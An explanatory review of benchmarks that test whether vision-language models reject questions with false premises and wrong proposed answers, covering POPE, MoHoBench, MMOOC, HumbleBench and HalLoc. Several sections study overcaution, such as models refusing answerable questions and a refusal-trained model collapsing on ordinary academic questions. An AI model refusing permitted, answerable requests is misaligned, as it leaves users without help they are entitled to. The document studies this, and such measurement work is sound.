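# Measuring whether vision-language models reject hallucinated questions and hallucinated answers

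## What hallucinated questions and hallucinated answers are

A vision-language model, also commonly called a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts, and answer questions about pictures, which researchers call visual question answering. Most tests of visual question answering give the model a sensible question and check its answer against a key. In a smaller group of tests, testers deliberately give the model a question that does not fit the picture, or a wrong answer to a question that does, and record whether the model notices and rejects the error.

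*Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three modules. A perceptual module, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A cross-modal module maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents text. The response module, a large language model, combines the visual information with the user's words and writes the reply. Developers train the vision and language parts separately, align them on images with captions, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The language model keeps what it learned from text, which Guo and colleagues count among the causes of error because it may be wrong or may conflict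 with the image.

### Two uses of "hallucination"

In most of the literature, a hallucination is something the model produces. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any inconsistency between generated content and either the input or established world knowledge. A model that describes apples as peaches contradicts the picture, and one that identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids also gets a fact about the world wrong. The word comes from psychology, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus.

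A "hallucinated question" or "hallucinated answer" contains a falsehood that the test's builders put there before the model produced any output. Rejection tests measure how the model responds to that falsehood.

The two uses of "hallucinated" both apply when a model accepts a question about a cat that isn't in the image and describes the cat. But a model can also invent a cat in a caption when nobody mentioned one, and it can reject a false question without inventing anything. A hallucination rate measured on captions therefore can't replace a measurement of rejection.

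### The question comes first

Suppose a photo shows a brown dog on a red sofa and no cat. "What colour is the sofa?" is a sound question because it fits the image and anyone who looks can answer it. If the tester shows the model "blue" as an option or a proposed answer, that is a hallucinated answer, which means a wrong answer presented to the model for a sound question.

A hallucinated question assumes or asks for something that the image does not support, so no direct answer is correct. If a photo shows a dog but no cat, "What colour is the cat's collar?" is a hallucinated question. It has a false premise, because it takes for granted that there is a cat. A question can also be defective because it asks for something nobody could tell from the photo, such as the dog's name.

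To classify a test item, one judges the question before looking at any answer. If the image does not support the question, the item is a hallucinated question, whatever answers come with it. A wrong answer counts as an answer-side error only when the image supports the question.

| Question | Answer the tester offers | Class of the item | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sofa? | Red | Sound question, correct answer | Accept "red" |
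| What colour is the sofa? | Blue | Hallucinated answer | Reject "blue" |
| Is there a cat in the photo? | Yes | Hallucinated answer | Reject "yes" |
| What colour is the cat's collar? | Blue | Hallucinated question | Point out that there is no cat |

The rule is necessary because every direct answer to the cat question is wrong, whatever colour it names. Even "The cat is not wearing a collar" is wrong, because it assumes there is a cat. A tester who started from the answers could count each of these as a separate hallucinated answer, and so record many answer errors for one bad question.

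Scores would also be wrong. Suppose the tester proposes "blue" and the model replies that the collar is green. A scorer who looked only at the answer would give the model credit for rejecting "blue", even though it described an animal that is not in the image.

Linguists have studied such questions for decades as questions with false presuppositions. In pragmatics, a presupposition is a condition that a speaker normally expects the other people in the conversation to accept already. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark built on questions from a web community, follows Kaplan's 1978 proposal that a question with a false presupposition has no direct answer and that the adequate reply is to negate the presupposition. For the photo, that reply is "There is no cat." *CREPE* also acknowledges that people can disagree about whether something is a presupposition, since that depends on context and on what the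 speakers expect, so cases less clear than the cat require judgement.

When only the answer is hallucinated, the model should reject the wrong option but still accept the question. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with multiple-choice questions that all include "None of the above".

### Unprompted and contextually triggered hallucination

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction. In unprompted hallucination, a language model responds to an accurate prompt with false information. In contextually triggered hallucination, the prompt is inaccurate and the model builds a false narrative around it. The paper credits the distinction to Vipula Rawte and colleagues.

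The terms "unprompted hallucination" and "contextually triggered hallucination" classify a model's outputs by the prompt that came before. Panickssery and colleagues turned these two kinds of output into two kinds of multiple-choice question for their experiments on Llama 2, a text-only model. For unprompted hallucination, they wrote a valid question and offered a valid answer and a fabricated one, which is a hallucinated answer. For contextually triggered hallucination, they wrote a question with a false assumption, which is a hallucinated question in text form, and offered one option that accepts the falsehood and another that flags the question as invalid.

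Panickssery and colleagues' published examples of the two types use the same falsehood, that the Marauder's Map, a fictional object from Harry Potter, helped bring the United States into the First World War. One question asks whether the map played a role, while the other assumes it did and asks what evidence supports its influence. "Is there a cat in the photo?" and "What colour is the cat's collar?" differ in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues pooled the two types into one dataset and reported one hallucination score, so their results cannot show which type Llama 2 handled worse.

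### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's response matches the answer key. If every question in a test has true premises, a model that never checks them does not lose accuracy as a result.

Training data can have the same gap. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) notes that every question in the training set Vision-OPD-6K is about an object in the image, and argues that training on such data teaches a model to accept whatever a question presupposes. In one of its examples, the photo shows either a scooter or a bicycle, and the question is about the other. Models trained on questions and answers describe the absent object, while a model trained on captioning identifies the object that is there and rejects the question. The explanation is plausible, but a few selected examples are not enough to establish it.

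The early hallucination benchmarks did include absent objects. They asked about them openly. Li and colleagues introduced POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, in 2023. They took 500 images from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and put six questions to the model about each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects were present and half were absent. The team picked the absent ones in three ways:

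- at random
- by how often the object appears in the whole collection
- by how often it appears together with objects that are in the photo, which proved the hardest version

Because half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that says "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy. On the hardest version, three of the five models (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT) said "yes" to at least 98.67% of the questions, and none of the three got above 50.77% accuracy. InstructBLIP did best, with 88.73% accuracy when the absent objects were random and 74.37% on the hardest version. The main metric was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" replies that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model affirms). A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 67%. F1 alone can therefore hide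 a bias towards "yes" that the share of "yes" replies would reveal.

Even a yes-or-no format leaves room for dispute about scoring. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading the "yes" or "no" from a model's output, and could not verify which one was used for any of the published baselines it surveyed.

*HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made yes/no questions harder to pass by luck. Experts wrote 1,129 questions on 346 images and altered 181 of those images by hand, for instance by flipping them or editing their text, so that the correct answer to a question could change between versions. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, answered 67.58% of the individual questions correctly by human scoring, compared with 45.96% for random guessing. It was right on every version of the image for only 31.42% of the questions, compared with 15.60% for random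 guessing, so a correct answer on one image was weak evidence that the model had read the picture.

POPE and HallusionBench share a limitation. Each question states a claim and asks the model to affirm or deny it, so the wording itself invites a check. A question with a false premise assumes the claim instead of asking about it. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) calls this a different demand, because the model has to recognise for itself that the request presupposes an absent object. Putting the false premise in a yes/no question doesn't solve the problem. If the cat has no collar, the tester asks "Is the cat's collar blue?", and the answer key says "no", a model that hallucinates a green collar is still marked correct.

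*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) objected to yes/no tests on other grounds, reporting that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed descriptions. Its benchmark, MMHal-Bench, uses open-ended questions instead, some about objects that are not in the image. Li and colleagues had checked two models for such disagreement and found almost none. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. This is good evidence that the two models' yes/no answers matched their captions, but it doesn't show how they handle false premises, because neither a request for a caption nor a question about whether an object is present contains one.

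*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares asking models whether an absent object is in an image with asking them a question that presupposes it is there. It builds on the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 finding that witnesses who hear a question presupposing an object are more likely to report later that they saw it, even if it was never there. For each of 258 photographs, Wang and colleagues chose an absent object that a viewer could easily confuse with something present, such as a magazine where the photo shows a newspaper. When asked outright whether the object was in the image, the models answered correctly 77.78% of the time on average. When asked where it was, for example in the upper or the lower half, they avoided the false premise only 43.51% of the time.

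These averages cover ten models, five of which the team also ran in a reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. In more than two thirds of the failures on "where" questions in that mode, the model had correctly said that the object was not in the photo when asked directly. Those failures are hard to attribute to poor perception. If the test had included only the direct questions, the same items would have counted as successes.

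The grading seems reliable enough to support a gap this large. A language model scored the responses, and it agreed with a human on 92% of a sample of 50 replies to the "where" questions. The design gives more reason for caution. "Upper half or lower half?" offers two replies that are both wrong, which may push a model towards picking one, and the team chose objects that resembled something in the photo. With ordinary absent objects in the same kind of question, the average was 72.76%. Wang and colleagues did not ask outright about those ordinary objects, so their data don't measure how much a false premise hurts performance when the object resembles nothing in the picture.

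## Questions a model should reject

A question about an absent cat is only one kind of hallucinated question, and the right response depends on how the question fails to fit the image. Suppose the brown dog in the earlier photo is asleep on the red sofa.

| Defect | Example | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise about an object | What colour is the cat's collar? | There is no cat |
| False premise about an attribute | Why did the dog's fur turn white? | The fur is brown |
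| False premise about a relation | What is the dog looking for under the sofa? | The dog is on the sofa |
| False premise about an action | What is the dog barking at? | The dog is asleep |
| Missing information | What is the dog's name? | The photo doesn't show this, so it cannot be determined |
| Wrong image | How many boats are in the harbour? | This is a photo of a dog on a sofa; is it the right one? |
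| Incoherent or invented question | How many florbits is the dog wearing? | "Florbit" isn't a word I know; what do you mean? |

The model should correct a false premise because the image shows that the user is wrong. If the model replied that the colour of the cat's collar "cannot be determined", the user might conclude that there is a cat with its collar out of view. The question about the dog's name needs no correction because the dog presumably has a name.

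A question paired with the wrong image usually also has a false premise. For example, the harbour question assumes that the image shows a harbour. But the premise may be true of the photo the user meant to send, so asking for that photo is more useful than saying there is no harbour. Testers create these mismatched pairs by shuffling questions and images, including in medicine. Incoherent or invented questions would be defective with any image, and neither of the two largest benchmarks described below, MoHoBench and MMOOC, has a category for them.

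In early work on some of these defects, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to write questions that nobody could answer by looking at the image, then sorted them into those with false premises and those with "insufficient context". Their dataset, *HaloQuest*, also includes questions written by language models. Of its 7,748 entries, 3,002 have false premises, 1,590 have insufficient context, and 3,156 are sound but difficult questions, such as ones about counting objects.

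Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 76.1% accuracy by human rating, followed by GPT-4o with 68.1%. No open model exceeded 35.9%, but the comparison is uneven because the team tested the GPT and Gemini models only on images without people. These figures are overall accuracies, not rejection ratios, because 183 of the 608 test items were sound questions.

### Refusal rates by type of question

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, built a larger test from 12,158 questions on 2,334 images, and intended every question to be unanswerable. AI models wrote the questions, which fall into four types. For a photo of elephants near water, the examples are:

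- false premises (2,623 questions): how the elephants keep warm in the snowy tundra
- context dependent (3,122): why they are gathering near the water at this time
- vague description (2,430): what colour "the thing behind them" is
- subjective or philosophical (3,983): whether the photo evokes a sense that all living beings are connected

The team tested 28 models and used a judge model, o3-mini, to decide whether each response was a refusal. The average refusal rate was 21.3%. Llama-3.2-90B had the highest rate, 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview the lowest, 7.4%. The judge's instructions list "The image does not depict..." as an example of a refusal, so a response that corrected a false premise could count as a refusal.

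In a smaller experiment, which gives the clearest results by question type, Zhu, Duan and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to five Llama and Qwen models. On average, the models refused 66.60% of the questions with false premises, 30.40% of the context-dependent questions, 12.24% of the vague ones and 3.52% of the subjective ones. They may have refused questions with false premises most often because the image contradicts those premises, whereas nothing in an image shows that background information is missing.

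The 3.52% on subjective questions is harder to call a failure. A user who hears that a photo evokes a feeling in someone else learns nothing false about the photo, and a model can reasonably offer an opinion if asked. Many of these questions are therefore not hallucinated questions as defined here. Subjective questions are also the largest of the four groups, so the overall average would probably be higher without them.

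The team deliberately made the test hard by keeping a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it. This also lowered the average, so the 21.3% doesn't estimate how often models refuse unanswerable questions in general. The five models were also among the 28 tested, and the selection put them at a particular disadvantage. The team reviewed only a sample of 100 questions by hand, and rated them 2.63 out of 3 on whether they were unanswerable and matched their type.

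MoHoBench contains no questions that a model should answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. In the paper's training experiments, one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to prefer honest refusals. Its refusal rate on questions about HaloQuest images rose from 29.69% to 99.91%, but its score on MMMU, a test of ordinary questions from many academic subjects, fell from 50.85 to 17.03. Another training method reached a refusal rate of 98.49% with no loss on MMMU. Refusal rates alone would not have revealed this difference between the two versions.

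*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Fuzzing means automatically altering test inputs to find ones that make a system fail. Even before fuzzing, open models hallucinated on 88% to 100% of the benchmark's "Refuse" subset, which tests whether models fail to refuse, with most at 99% or above. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 68.5%, while the other GPT and Gemini models ranged from 82% to 88.5%.

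These rates probably overstate the problem. When Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic measure with human judgements, it caught 90.5% of the hallucinations people identified, but its F1 score was only 0.683. These figures imply a precision of about 55%, so people found no hallucination in nearly half of the responses the measure flagged. The comparison wasn't specific to the "Refuse" subset, where the measure may be more or less reliable. The near-100% scores are good evidence that the subset is hard for open models, but they can't show which of those models handles it better.

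### False premises across several turns

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model corrects a user who keeps describing something wrongly. It uses 1,080 images, with a ten-turn conversation about one object in each. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same wrong description. The error can concern the object's identity (calling a train a bus), an attribute such as its colour, or its location (saying "left" for "right"). Two models judge whether each reply corrects the error, and the score is the average of their judgments.

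The main measure, CorrTP@K, covers all the false-premise turns up to turn K:

CorrTP@K = false-premise turns with a correction ÷ all false-premise turns

The false premises begin at turn 4. A model that corrects the user only at that turn scores 1 at K = 4 but 1/7 (about 0.14) at K = 10.

Across 20 models and all seven turns, the models corrected an average of about 56% of identity errors, 41% of attribute errors and 15% of location errors. They wrongly corrected only about 1% of accurate descriptions, so they weren't objecting indiscriminately. The rates depended partly on which wrong words were used. With other substitutions, location errors were still clearly the least corrected, but the difference between identity and attributes did not persist. Some models also corrected the user less often after the first false-premise turn.

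Ma and colleagues don't count a reply without a correction as an error. If the only vehicle in the photo is a blue train and someone asks what colour the bus is, "blue" may be a helpful answer. Philosophers of language call it accommodation when a listener goes along with what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. A low correction rate could therefore mean either that the model detected the mistake and answered anyway, or that it didn't detect it.

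One result suggests that accommodation isn't the whole explanation. Models corrected wrong attributes about 50% of the time on images with a single clear object, but only 34% of the time on images with several overlapping ones. A cooperative speaker would have more reason to correct the error when there are several objects, because a wrong description can make it unclear which object the user means. The models may have been worse at detecting the error in crowded images, or the wrong attribute may sometimes have fitted another object.

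Wang and colleagues' PVFH-Bench uses absent objects that resemble something in the photo. It offers evidence on whether mentioning such an object affects what a model writes next, but only within the same response, because each item is a single question. The team ran five models with and without written reasoning. On "where" questions that assumed the look-alike object was present, average accuracy fell from 60.93% without reasoning to 40.16% with it. On the same kind of question about ordinary absent objects, it fell by about 10 points.

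Reasoning did not lower accuracy when models were asked directly whether the look-alike object was present. Averaged over the same five models, accuracy was 79% without reasoning and 81% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model keeps the false premise as it reasons and treats weak visual cues as support for it. The pattern fits that explanation, but for two of the five, the reasoning version is a separately trained model, so differences in training may account for part of the drop on false-premise questions.

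### When refusal is the error

A model should still answer some questions that contain a false claim. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of asking what object is in the centre of "this painting by Picasso from 1920" when the image is a photograph. The claim about Picasso is false, but the object can still be identified from the image.

The Picasso question is a hard case for the definition of a hallucinated question. It assumes something the image doesn't support, but it isn't a hallucinated question because a direct answer can still be correct. A quick check is to delete the false claim and see whether a sensible question remains. Here, "What object is in the centre?" remains. But if a man in a photo has no hat, deleting the hat from "What colour is the man's hat?" leaves nothing to ask. The best reply to the Picasso question names the object and mentions that the image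 is a photograph.

MMOOC sorts its more than 41,000 image-question pairs on the same principle. If the image still supports an answer to the core question, the item is "shifted in-context" and the model should answer. If the image and general knowledge together are not enough, the item is "out-of-context" and the model should refuse. The team then assigns each item a type according to the main source of the problem. Besides misleading premises, the answerable types include:

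- partial answerability, where the image supports only part of the question, such as what a person is doing and what the weather is like when the photo doesn't show the weather
- image-question mismatch, where the question describes the wrong scene but asks about something visible, such as what is on the table "at this formal dinner event" when the photo shows a beach

Three models separately judged whether each generated question was answerable, and the team kept only the questions on which all three agreed. People then reviewed every remaining item. This makes the answer key more dependable but removes borderline cases, so MMOOC tests models on questions that are more clearly answerable or unanswerable.

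The table averages the scores that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published for each of the 18 models tested. Each figure is the share of questions refused for out-of-context types and the share answered correctly for shifted types.

| Type | Right response | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual false premise | Refuse | 40% | 17% | 55% |
| Missing knowledge or background | Refuse | 36% | 24% | 41% |
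| Ambiguous image or wording | Refuse | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| Unclear logic or symbols | Refuse | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Uncertain spatial or physical context | Refuse | 15% | 52% | 17% |
| Misleading premise | Answer | 76% | 83% | 70% |
| Partial answerability | Answer | 72% | 73% | 44% |
| Image-question mismatch | Answer | 60% | 83% | 77% |

A model that always answers can score higher on answerable questions without being able to tell the two groups apart, especially in a yes/no format, where guessing is right about half the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 2% of the yes/no questions with false premises and still got 56% of those with misleading premises right.

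On open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-27B refused 84% of the false premises and correctly answered 92% of the questions with misleading premises, so a model can do both well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 34% and 22%. Excessive caution alone can't explain both low scores, because an overcautious model would have refused more of the false premises. The cause remains unclear because the accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from unnecessary refusals.

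Question format also changes which type looks hardest. In MMOOC's open-ended format, models refused false premises far more often than questions with uncertain spatial context, but in multiple choice they refused the spatial questions more often. MoHoBench's finding that models refuse false premises most often agrees with MMOOC's open-ended results but may not hold in multiple choice.

When a question has a false premise, MMOOC's reference answer is "I can't answer", although correcting the premise would help the user more. On yes/no questions with false premises, the average refusal rate was 40%, but judge models gave the explanations an average score of 59%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 44% and 82.5%. Some responses evidently identified the false premise without counting as refusals, so the refusal rate may miss some successes.

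Small differences between models deserve little weight. Almost all of the published refusal rates are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 questions per type and format. If that was the sample size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also paired questions from three existing benchmarks with the wrong images. The 18 models refused an average of 74% of the open-ended questions, 62% of the multiple-choice ones and 39% of the yes/no ones. Refusal rates on the yes/no questions ranged from 0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 94% for GPT-4o. The yes/no average may be low partly because some of these questions make sense with any photo. For example, if a photo has no boat, a model should answer "Is there a boat in the image?" with "no" rather than refuse.

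As a further check, the team gave the models questions without an image. Refusal rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 92% for Gemma-4-26B. The team's explanation is that some models recognise defective questions by their wording, or are quick to refuse. But a model may also have refused because a question about a picture can't be answered without the picture.

Prompting can shift the balance between refusing and answering. When instructed to refuse unsupported questions, Qwen3-VL-8B did better on out-of-context items and worse on answerable ones. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance. But in PVFH-Bench, reasoning made models worse at resisting false premises about look-alike objects. Reasoning may help a model catch an obvious mismatch but mislead it when the image contains something that looks like evidence for the false premise.

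## Answers a model should reject

Researchers use three tasks to test whether a model rejects a wrong answer to a sound question. For the photo of the brown dog asleep on the red sofa, they look like this:

| Task | What the tester shows | Right response | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reject option | What colour is the sofa? Blue, green, grey, black or none of the above | None of the above | 20% for a random choice |
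| Judging one proposed answer | What colour is the sofa? Someone answered "blue". Is that correct? | No | 50% for a random "yes" or "no" |
| Marking false words | "A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa" | Mark "blue" | F1 of 20% for marking every word |

In the multiple-choice task, the model has to compare the sofa's colour with four options and recognise that none may match. Judging one answer takes a single comparison. When marking false words, the model also has to check the dog, its fur, whether it is asleep and where it is lying, because nothing singles out the sofa's colour. A model that marked all nine words would catch the false one but wrongly mark the other eight. Its precision would be 1/9 and its recall 1, which gives the F1 of 20%.

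Testers also need to mix in items where the right answer is on offer, so that a model can't succeed by always rejecting.

### "None of the above" in HumbleBench

HumbleBench, the benchmark from *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tests whether models can reject wrong answers. It has 22,831 questions, each with four ordinary options and "None of the above". The team started with 4,500 photos from the Panoptic Scene Graph dataset, which lists the objects in each photo and the relations between them, such as a cake in front of a cup. The dataset has no labels for attributes such as colour, so the team had InstructBLIP describe each object from a cropped image. GPT-4-Turbo then used the labels and descriptions to write about ten questions per photo, 41,843 in total.

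Four team members compared every question with its photo. They deleted 45% of the questions and corrected the answer key for another 11%, leaving 7,224 questions about objects, 7,528 about relations and 8,079 about attributes. Of the attribute questions they corrected, 55.7% had originally been keyed as "None of the above" even though one of the other options was right.

"None of the above" is correct for 14.57% of the final questions. A model that never chose it but answered every other question correctly would score 85.43% overall, higher than any of the 27 tested models. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability to reject wrong answers. For nine of the models, the table separates this ability from the ability to choose the correct answer when one is listed.

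| Model | Accuracy when the right answer is listed | Chose "none" when correct | Chose "none" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.59% | 51.78% | 4.65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.81% | 52.38% | 4.89% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 78.63% | 47.38% | 5.97% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.63% | 43.47% | 4.20% |
| GPT-5 | 78.42% | 38.41% | 3.12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.99% | 34.59% | 1.57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.98% | 32.33% | 3.20% |
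| Molmo-D-7B | 76.94% | 10.75% | 0.51% |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.90% | 65.32% | 28.64% |

The two Gemini models had the highest overall accuracy apart from Qwen3-VL-235B, but they chose "None of the above" in only about half of the cases where it was correct. Eight of the 20 open models in the first two groups the team tested chose it in less than 20% of those cases, which is worse than random guessing. The option's position doesn't explain these low rates, because the average for those 20 models fell only from 25.74% to 24.21% when the team shuffled the options.

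### Why the two scores rank models differently

Qwen2.5-VL is far better than Cambrian at picking the correct answer when it is listed, but Cambrian chooses "None of the above" twice as often when that is the correct choice. Cambrian also chooses it for more than a quarter of the questions whose correct answer is listed, so its high rejection rate comes partly from a general tendency to choose that option.

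Signal detection theory offers a way to separate that readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of correct rejections) − z(share of wrong rejections)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A model that rejects equally often whether or not the right answer is listed has a d′ of 0. Cambrian's d′ is 0.96 and Qwen2.5-VL's is 1.39, so Qwen2.5-VL is better at telling when to reject, even though it rejects less.

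Applying the formula to the published rates gives a d′ of about 1.49 for Claude-Haiku-5.5 and 1.76 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Claude-Haiku-5.5 caught more of the cases with no right answer despite its lower d′, apparently because it needed less evidence to reject. The measure assumes that the evidence in both kinds of question follows normal curves of equal width, so small differences in d′ mean little.

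Telling models to be cautious had a similar effect. In HumbleBench, instructing the 20 models to prefer "None of the above" if in doubt raised correct rejections from 25.74% to 37.43%. But wrong rejections also rose, from 5.23% to 11.15%, and the average d′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02, so the models rejected more often without getting better at distinguishing when they should.

Five annotators with university degrees each answered 100 questions, half of them taken unchanged from the benchmark. On the unchanged questions, the annotators chose "None of the above" 67.5% of the time when it was correct, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best model on this measure. They also chose it more often when it was wrong, 7.6% of the time compared with 3.3%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.9, which means the annotators and the model were about equally good at distinguishing the two cases.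 The annotators' advantage may therefore come from a greater willingness to reject the listed answers, but 40 human responses to questions where "None of the above" was correct are too few to be sure.

For the other half of the questions, the team replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. People chose "None of the above" for 62% of these. On a version that only removed the right answer, the open models averaged 24.26%, although GLM-4.1V-Thinking reached 60.8%. People's scores suggest 100% is an unrealistic standard. All five annotators answered 25 unchanged questions. The majority agreed with the answer key on 21 and disagreed on one, and there was no majority on the other three.

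### What a reject option changes

A reject option is a hint that every other option might be wrong. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much models depend on this hint by removing the right answer from questions about videos, as Miyai and colleagues had done for still images in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. On one set of videos, Gemini-2.5-Flash chose "None of the above" 33.9% of the time when it was listed. When the prompt instead said that the model could reply that no option was correct, it did so 43.6% of the time. With neither hint, it rejected the options 2.4% of the time, and none of the other ten models did so more often.

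The near-zero rejection rates without a hint may reflect the prompt's instruction to select one of the options rather than a failure to notice the missing answer. Scores also depend on the kind of hint. Eight of the eleven models rejected less often when they had to write the rejection themselves, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rejection rate rose from 19.9% to 61.7%.

The team also asked two models to check each option against the video before answering. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "None of the above" 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. The original questions had no reject option, so the results don't show whether the prompt also made the model reject right answers.

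*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) measured the loss of accuracy in a separate experiment by adding "None of the above" while keeping the right answer. InternVL 2.5-8B's accuracy on CUB, a set of bird photos, fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. When the right answer was missing, models rejected the remaining options almost perfectly only if those options came from unrelated subjects. A benchmark's choice of wrong options can therefore make rejection look easy or hard.

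Listing options can also make models less likely to reject a defective question. *VisionTrap* (2025) uses unanswerable questions, and in one category GPT-4o declined to answer 57.1% of them when given a list of options and 89.2% without one.

Choosing "None of the above" also doesn't show what the model noticed. HumbleBench replaced its photos with random noise, which makes every question a hallucinated one because a question about a sofa's colour, for example, no longer has a sofa to refer to. Qwen2.5-VL chose "None of the above" for 90.52% of these items and VILA1.5 for 12.74%. Qwen2.5-VL scored much higher on noise than on real photos (32.33%), but noise is also much easier to notice than a plausible wrong colour.

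### Judging one proposed answer

In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) used yes/no questions to test whether models reject wrong claims that fit common associations, such as "Is the lemon purple?" for an image that also contains an aubergine. Half of the questions had "yes" as the right answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy on attributes was close to that, at 47% when the wrong claim came from associations in language and 52% when it came from associations with the image.

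The published rates imply that the models rejected about 65% to 71% of the wrong claims about attributes. They also rejected about 70% of the true ones, so the rejections were indiscriminate. On questions in the same yes/no format about scenes, such as the weather or the type of place, the models answered "yes" about 80% of the time and rejected only 3% or 4% of the wrong claims.

Adding a third choice to yes-or-no questions complicates scoring. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) let models answer "Unknown" to POPE's questions about objects. Some models rarely used it, while others used it often when the image was badly degraded. If a clear photo shows no cat, "Unknown" neither accepts nor rejects the false claim that there is one, so a tester should count it separately from "no".

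### Marking the false words in a longer answer

HalLoc's main purpose is to test the third task. Park and colleagues built it by planting errors in text that was true of an image. They began with questions from an existing dataset, GQA, and collected wrong answers in several ways:

- taking a property from another object in the image, so that a glass window suggests a "glass shelf"
- choosing objects, properties or scenes that often occur together
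- reusing wrong alternatives that were already in the GQA questions
- collecting wrong answers from two vision-language models, and keeping one only if three models agreed that the image did not support it

GPT-4 then found a suitable place in the text and inserted the wrong answer, with up to three attempts. In captions, it succeeded for 57% of object errors but only 30% of relation errors, so the finished captions underrepresent errors that were hard to insert. Six crowdworkers checked 100 samples from each part of the dataset. They judged 91% of the planted errors to be false, so a perfect detector would still disagree with some labels.

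The dataset has 155,953 samples and labels each token (a word or part of a word). The labels also include the type of error (object, attribute, relation or scene). Park and colleagues used the data to train a small separate detector, so the detector's scores don't show whether a vision-language model would reject the errors itself.

The length of the text has a large effect on those scores. On one-word answers, the detector had an F1 of 0.95, but 91% of the words in that part of HalLoc are false, so marking every word as false would also give 0.95. In captions, about 5% of words are false, and marking every word as false would give about 0.09. The detector's 0.71 on captions is therefore much better evidence that it can locate errors. A simpler method, based on the probability LLaVA assigned to each word, reached 0.17.

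Scores also depend on which words the answer key marks as false. HalLoc labels both the property and the object in an attribute error, so if only the color is wrong in "blue sofa", both words count as false. A model that marked only "blue" would have 50% recall and an F1 of 67%. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) instead told annotators to mark the least text that would need changing, so marking only "blue" would earn a perfect score.

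### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planting errors takes little effort and lets the tester control their number and type. But the results may be misleading if models make different mistakes on their own. *ZINA* (2025) compared 6,854 model-written descriptions, in which people had labelled the errors, with synthetic ones. The false passages were generally similar in length and the overall distributions of errors were similar, but the two sets of errors could still differ in how hard they are to find.

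To test difficulty directly in *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro write captions averaging more than 200 words for 1,000 images. Annotators corrected the mistakes, which produced a set of real errors and a set of clean captions. Gemini-3-Flash then planted new errors in the clean captions, and GPT-5.2 tried to find them without seeing the image. The team removed the errors GPT-5.2 caught, so finding the rest should require looking at the image.

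The planted errors were still far easier to find. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.45 on planted errors and 0.07 on real ones, and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had 0.64 and 0.10. GPT-5.4 found 61% of the planted false words and 9% of the real ones. False words may be rarer in the real captions, which would lower precision, but that can't account for the drop in recall. The different mix of error types can't fully account for it either, because GPT-5.4's recall for colour errors alone fell from 70% to 7%.

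One likely reason is that models make mistakes where an image is hard to interpret, and other models have the same difficulty there. A planted error can involve something easy to see. Annotators may also have corrected borderline claims that a model could reasonably accept. Whatever the cause, a detection rate for planted errors shouldn't be used to estimate how many natural errors a model would catch.

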